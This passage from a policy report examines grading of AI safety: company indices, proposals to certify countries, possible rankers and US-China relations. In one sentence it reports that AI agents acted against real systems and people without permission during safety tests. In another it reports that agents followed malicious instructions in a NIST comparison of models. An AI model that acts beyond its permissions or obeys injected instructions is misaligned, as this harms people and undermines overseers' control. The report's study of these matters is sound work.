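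The two Chinese companies averaged 29 points for transparency, compared with 36.5 for the American companies other than IBM. Neither Chinese company wrote its own report, so missing information could account for much of that gap. It is a less convincing explanation for Chinese companies' low scores on the AI Safety Index, a large part of which is due to none of them having published a safety framework.

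The reviewers' harshest criticism was that the Chinese companies relied on their government to deal with extreme risks, which one reviewer called "complete passivity". But there is a serious argument for leaving such decisions to the state. A law applies to every company, and none can drop it because a rival is catching up, as the top four companies did with their pledges to pause. Chinese regulators can require a security assessment before a company releases a model, and can fine companies up to 5 per cent of their turnover or suspend their services. The index also marks companies down for relying on regulation, which is a little odd because Tegmark, whose institute produces it, has argued that self-regulation does not work.

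The reviewers' criticism is more justified for risks that Chinese law does not yet cover. According to FLI's summary, no binding national rule in China explicitly deals with extreme risks from the most advanced models. A Chinese company that waits for the government may have no plan for those risks. The criticism would be less fair where China already has rules. In December 2025 the reviewers praised Chinese companies for labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents, both of which Chinese law requires. A fairer index would give equal credit to voluntary and legally required safeguards, provided there was evidence that they worked.

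### What do company grades do to relations between countries?

No government appears to have publicly protested a company's grade, whereas Russia and China both attacked their own grades on human trafficking. A company's grade is not a direct accusation against its government or citizens. The AI Safety Index is also harder to portray as an attack on China because companies on three continents received failing grades. FLI stressed that poor safety was a global problem.

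People can still read company grades as national ones. An American institute ranked four American or American-owned companies highest and contrasted Mistral's last place with Europe's strict AI laws. The Beijing AI safety index used an earlier set of FLI's grades to score countries.

The new indicator on military use brings disputes between governments into the index. FLI's report mentions American allegations that Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud support the Chinese military, which Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud deny. It also records criticism of Anthropic's work for the American military, so the indicator does not target only China. But a Chinese company could reasonably object if accusations from a rival government affected its safety grade.

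The survey may do more for cooperation than the grades, because it gives regulators and researchers abroad useful information that they would otherwise lack. In 2025 Z.ai was the only company in the index that let outside evaluators publish their safety results without censorship, despite its low overall grade, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI acknowledged restrictions on what evaluators could publish before a release.

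### Did a grade cause any of these changes?

Stanford's request for reports almost certainly caused companies to disclose more in 2024. FLI's survey probably caused some smaller disclosures, and may have contributed to Anthropic's decision to publish its whistleblowing policy. Both groups asked specific questions and talked to the companies, so the questions may have mattered more than the grades. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, but he runs the institute that publishes it and gave no example of a decision it had changed.

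No comparable evidence shows that a grade made a company delay a release, test a model more thoroughly or keep a difficult promise. Nobody has compared graded AI companies with similar ungraded ones, as Kelley and Simmons did with countries. Such a comparison would be difficult because there are few leading developers and most now have grades. Companies might also have made some changes privately, and these would not appear in the public record.

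Company indices may have more influence through lawmakers. Wan and colleagues report that the first transparency index contributed to the EU AI Act's disclosure rules and a bill in the US Congress. Laws could then make companies disclose information they had kept private despite low scores. Independent auditing may follow a similar pattern. FLI has repeatedly criticised companies for lacking it, but six companies agreed to hire outside auditors only as part of an accord with the White House, which announced the deadline in December 2026.

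## Who could grade countries on AI, and would the United States and China accept it?

No existing body has both the access it would need to grade countries on AI safety and the trust of the United States and China. The most developed proposal would create a new body and restrict trade in AI goods with countries that failed its audits. That threat might sway many governments, but it may have less effect on the United States and China, because their companies build most of the advanced models and both countries can retaliate. As of late 2026, they have agreed to warn each other about AI accidents, which is a much smaller commitment than letting an outsider grade them.

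### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify how well countries regulate AI. The proposal is based on the international bodies that deal with aviation, shipping and money laundering. The organization would not cover AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes. National regulators would normally inspect the companies.

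The founding governments would first agree on minimum standards. In one version that Trager and colleagues sketch, a country would have to license large AI companies, data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and models trained with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Companies would describe each model to the regulator before building it. Such thresholds go out of date quickly. California's 2025 law on advanced AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times as many.

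Auditors would then check whether a country had adopted the standards and could enforce them, much as FATF grades both laws and their effectiveness. A small country without its own regulator could ask the organization to inspect its companies, but would still have to punish violations itself. A country that passed would receive a certificate instead of a rank, so every country could pass.

Certified countries would refuse imports made with AI from uncertified ones, and could also stop selling them advanced chips. In the stronger version, a country must write these restrictions into its own law to be certified. Governments often avoid punishing each other because each would rather leave the burden to others. Here the punishment would be automatic, and governments would have to act together to stop it. The weakness is that if a large market left, others might follow. *International governance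 of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) lists not needing a treaty as another advantage, and *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) suggests that a few major countries could start the system.

An example with invented numbers shows when the threat would work. Suppose a country earns $10 billion a year from selling AI goods abroad, and meeting the standards would cost it $2 billion a year. Certified countries buy half of those goods and have a 90 per cent chance of enforcing the ban. Staying out would cost the country an expected 0.5 × 0.9 × $10 billion = $4.5 billion a year, so it should join. But if it could retaliate harshly enough to cut the chance of enforcement to 30 per cent, the expected loss would be only $1.5 billion, and it would do better to stay out.

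### Would certification work?

Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review of research on treaties that gives their certification plan some support. It found that most treaties had failed to achieve their aims, but that those with trade or finance provisions did better. Two trends they cite are weaker evidence. They point out that airline accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers rose many thousandfold. But aircraft improved enormously over those 75 years, and regular international audits began only in 1999. Compliance with FATF's rules also grew, but mainly on paper.

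The import ban would be hard to enforce. A customs officer can check where a car was made but not which AI model helped design it, and anyone can download an open model. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. They argue that trade law would permit the restrictions for safety or national security, as long as the restrictions were not arbitrary or disguised protectionism.

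Governments might also use the audits to spy on one another. Trager and colleagues propose that national regulators inspect the companies, so that foreign auditors would see only how the regulator works. But the people who set the standards would still need to know some secrets. For example, if a company found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, a limit based on computing power would be too high. The company's government could recommend a lower limit without explaining why, but a rival government would have little reason to trust the recommendation. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) raises a similar concern about inspections under stricter agreements, and adds that governments may fear that others will cheat secretly.

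A more basic problem is that the United States and China would probably both fail at first. The United States has no national licensing law for advanced models, and China's binding rules do not explicitly cover extreme risks. The founders would therefore have to either restrict trade with the two main suppliers of advanced AI or grade so leniently that the certificate meant little.

Few other countries could meet strict standards either. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions without a developer of the most advanced models. Only 22 per cent of the provisions in the study were in binding law. Outside the EU, none legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

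Later proposals change the penalty for noncompliance or who judges compliance. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would let only compliant members of a new agency import the most advanced chips. Governments could control these chips more easily than software because so few companies can make them. The proposal concedes that this could create a hierarchy of states and tension with China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would instead have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence, with each checking compliance for itself. This arrangement needs no neutral judge, but both countries would have to give up far more than they would for a safety certificate.

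Another option is to certify AI systems or companies. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) suggests that accredited private auditors could issue certificates that many countries recognise, so that regulators would not have to rely directly on each other's judgement. Several AI companies are already certified under an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. According to CEPA, a research institute in Washington, this certification confirms that a company has a process for managing AI risks but does not guarantee that its models are safe from misuse.

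### Ranking AI systems

Governments could also grade products. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) suggested that governments test commercially available AI systems for qualities such as fairness and publish the rankings. Buyers would be better informed, and companies would compete for the top places. They give the example of a 2018 project that found that commercial face-analysis systems worked less well for some genders and skin types. IBM, one of the companies tested, then updated its system.

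With their method, a government needs only the access an ordinary customer has. But the method would reveal nothing about unreleased models or how well a company protects its models from theft. Whittlestone and Clark also wanted governments to compare countries, but mainly on the strength of their AI research and industries.

The US government has since published something similar. In September 2025 its AI testing centre at NIST compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The tests may have been sound, and buyers could use the findings. But when a minister uses a safety test to promote his own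 country's products, the other country has good reason to doubt later tests from that country.

### Five possible rankers

The table compares who might grade countries. Its entries are judgements, since no official body has yet tried.

| Ranker | Who would trust it | Access | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government | Some of its allies | Its own companies, foreign models on sale, intelligence | Chips or access to its market |
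| A club of allies | Its members | Members' regulators and companies, but little in a rival country | Chips and several markets at once |
| A UN body | Many countries, but not the current US administration | Whatever each government allows | Nothing, unless members agree on a penalty |
| The network of government AI institutes | Its members, but probably not China | Models that companies agree to share | A place in joint tests, technical help |
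| A private institute | Depends on its funders and home country | Public documents and voluntary surveys | Nothing directly |

The rankers that could impose the heaviest penalties are also the ones a rival would trust least. Trager and colleagues expect a club of countries to agree faster and share more information, but to have less legitimacy among non-members. But a club can grow. Seven rich democracies launched FATF in 1989, and China joined in 2007. FATF then published peer evaluations of the United States in 2016 and China in 2019, and both countries received some poor marks. They can evidently tolerate public grades from a body they help to run, at least when it is unlikely to put them on its lists. But an AI body that never punished its strongest members would have little influence over most of the development of advanced AI.

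The network of institutes has the most relevant expertise, but it could lose the cooperation it depends on if it graded countries. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two AI companies each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real systems and people without permission during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded 19 such events across ten test runs. If the network had been about to grade the United Kingdom, the institute would have had a reason not to disclose them. Schwab and colleagues also found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample had the power to act on their findings, so the network would probably need governments to enforce its grades.

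### Why the United States and China are harder to pressure

Trafficking and money laundering occur almost everywhere, and the worst-graded countries are often small or poor. Advanced AI is developed in far fewer countries. Schwab and colleagues checked developers in their 20 jurisdictions using other researchers' published estimates of computing power. They found that none, including Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, had trained a model above California's threshold by July 2026. Most countries' grades would therefore depend on how they regulated models built elsewhere.

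A small economy on the grey list needs foreign banks, and Thailand needed European buyers for its fish. Neither the United States nor China needs the other's approval in that way, and each can hurt the other. China restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs. In September 2026 the White House was still working to return shipments to "appropriate levels", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). China could respond the same way to a ban on its AI goods.

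Outsiders arguably still have some leverage. China wants advanced chips that American companies design, and the United States and its allies control much of the supply. If Washington offered chips in return for better safety practices, Beijing might accept inspections it would otherwise refuse. But American export controls are mainly about military and economic rivalry, so China could not expect better safety to end them. Even Trager and colleagues say a certificate would probably be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips. Pakistan, by contrast, knew that completing its tasks would get it off the grey list. American officials kept chip controls out of the talks when they proposed an AI incident alert system to China in September (Stanciuc 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

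Access to other markets could also matter, because American and Chinese companies both want customers abroad. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether strict rules in one market would improve safety in others. One side argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers extra safety documents, so the rules might improve only the paperwork. The other side replies that many measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would be expensive, so the safety improvements could spread beyond Europe. The second argument is plausible for the most advanced models, provided the EU enforces its rules against powerful foreign companies.

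Fear of accidents gives the two governments a reason to cooperate even without a penalty for refusing. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts saw room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management despite American accusations that China steals AI technology. American nuclear operators accepted inspections partly because one accident could have ruined them all, but unlike the two governments, they were not military rivals. A grade is also of little use unless people trust whoever gives it, while a government can use a warning even from a rival it distrusts.

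### What the two governments wanted in 2026

The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments at home. On 29 September, it announced an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president presented it as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them.

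The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published the ones the companies had agreed to. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company agreed to do | Due by |
|---|---|
| Set up its own model safety team | End of December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Say which technical safeguards it will introduce, and when | End of December 2026 |
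| Adopt minimum standards for these safeguards | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet to check its compliance | End of January 2027 |

Outside auditors could give foreign governments better evidence than a company's own assurances. But each company hires its own auditor, which may make the auditor reluctant to criticise it. The companies must hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, but there is no deadline for finishing an audit. None of the five commitments requires a company to publish the findings. If the auditors did publish them, a ranker could at least record whether each company had completed an audit and fixed the serious problems.

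Washington has been more hostile to international oversight. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. The month before, the UN General Assembly had created a scientific panel on AI, and in February 2026 the United States voted against appointing its 40 members. A UN body that graded countries would go much further than this panel, which may not prescribe policies in its reports and does not cover military AI.

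China wants the UN to have a central role. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative supported talks at the UN about an international institution for AI and called for tests based on levels of risk. It also opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI development. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. A Chinese safety framework published that September warned about losing control of AI. Beijing therefore has no objection in principle to international testing or institutions, but it would very likely reject grades from an American-led club. Supporting a UN institution also doesn't mean it would let UN inspectors into its own companies.

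The two governments have made more progress with each other. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to start talks on AI safety, and in September, along with the incident channel, they scheduled a dialogue for November. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described an earlier round that month, held during trade consultations, as candid and constructive. US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue should protect both countries from risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described the talks as upcoming.

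These talks already raise the problem of spying. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials saw the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read such comments and will probably be careful about what they reveal. A public grade based on what they disclosed would give them another reason to be careful.

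The United States and China might accept a factual record that each could check, or a review by a body in which each had a veto. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that states might cooperate only if they can verify one another's compliance. A third party's grade would not be enough if neither side could check the evidence behind it.

### Four designs compared

The next table compares four ways of grading countries on AI. "E" marks entries based on evidence from a comparable scheme in another field, and "I" marks entries that are mostly inference. Nobody has tested any of these designs on AI safety between states.

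| Design | Pressure to change | Candour | Gaming | Resentment | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public ranks | Modest (E) | Low, because admitting a problem can cost a place (I) | High (E) | High if the ranker is a rival (I) | Low unless they cover companies' defences (I) |
| Public tiers after a private warning | Strong when trade or finance is at stake (E) | Better before publication than after (I) | High for laws, lower for tested practice (E) | Common, though governments may still reform (E) | Higher if a tier reveals weak defences (I) |
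| Confidential peer review | Strong only with a regulator or insurer behind it (E) | Probably the highest (I) | Hard for outsiders to detect (I) | Low (I) | Inspectors may learn secrets (I) |
| Published yes-or-no facts | Weak without a penalty (I) | Little affected, since most of the facts are already public (I) | High if a document is enough (E) | Low (I) | Low for facts about laws and inspections (I) |

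The evidence is strongest on pressure and gaming, because researchers can count new laws and compare official scores with other measures. It is much weaker on candour, because nobody can count the accidents that governments chose not to report. The IMF's experience does suggest that officials hold back when they expect publication, and nuclear operators say the same. The entries on resentment would also depend on who does the ranking. China might accept a tier from a body it helped to run but denounce the same tier from Washington.
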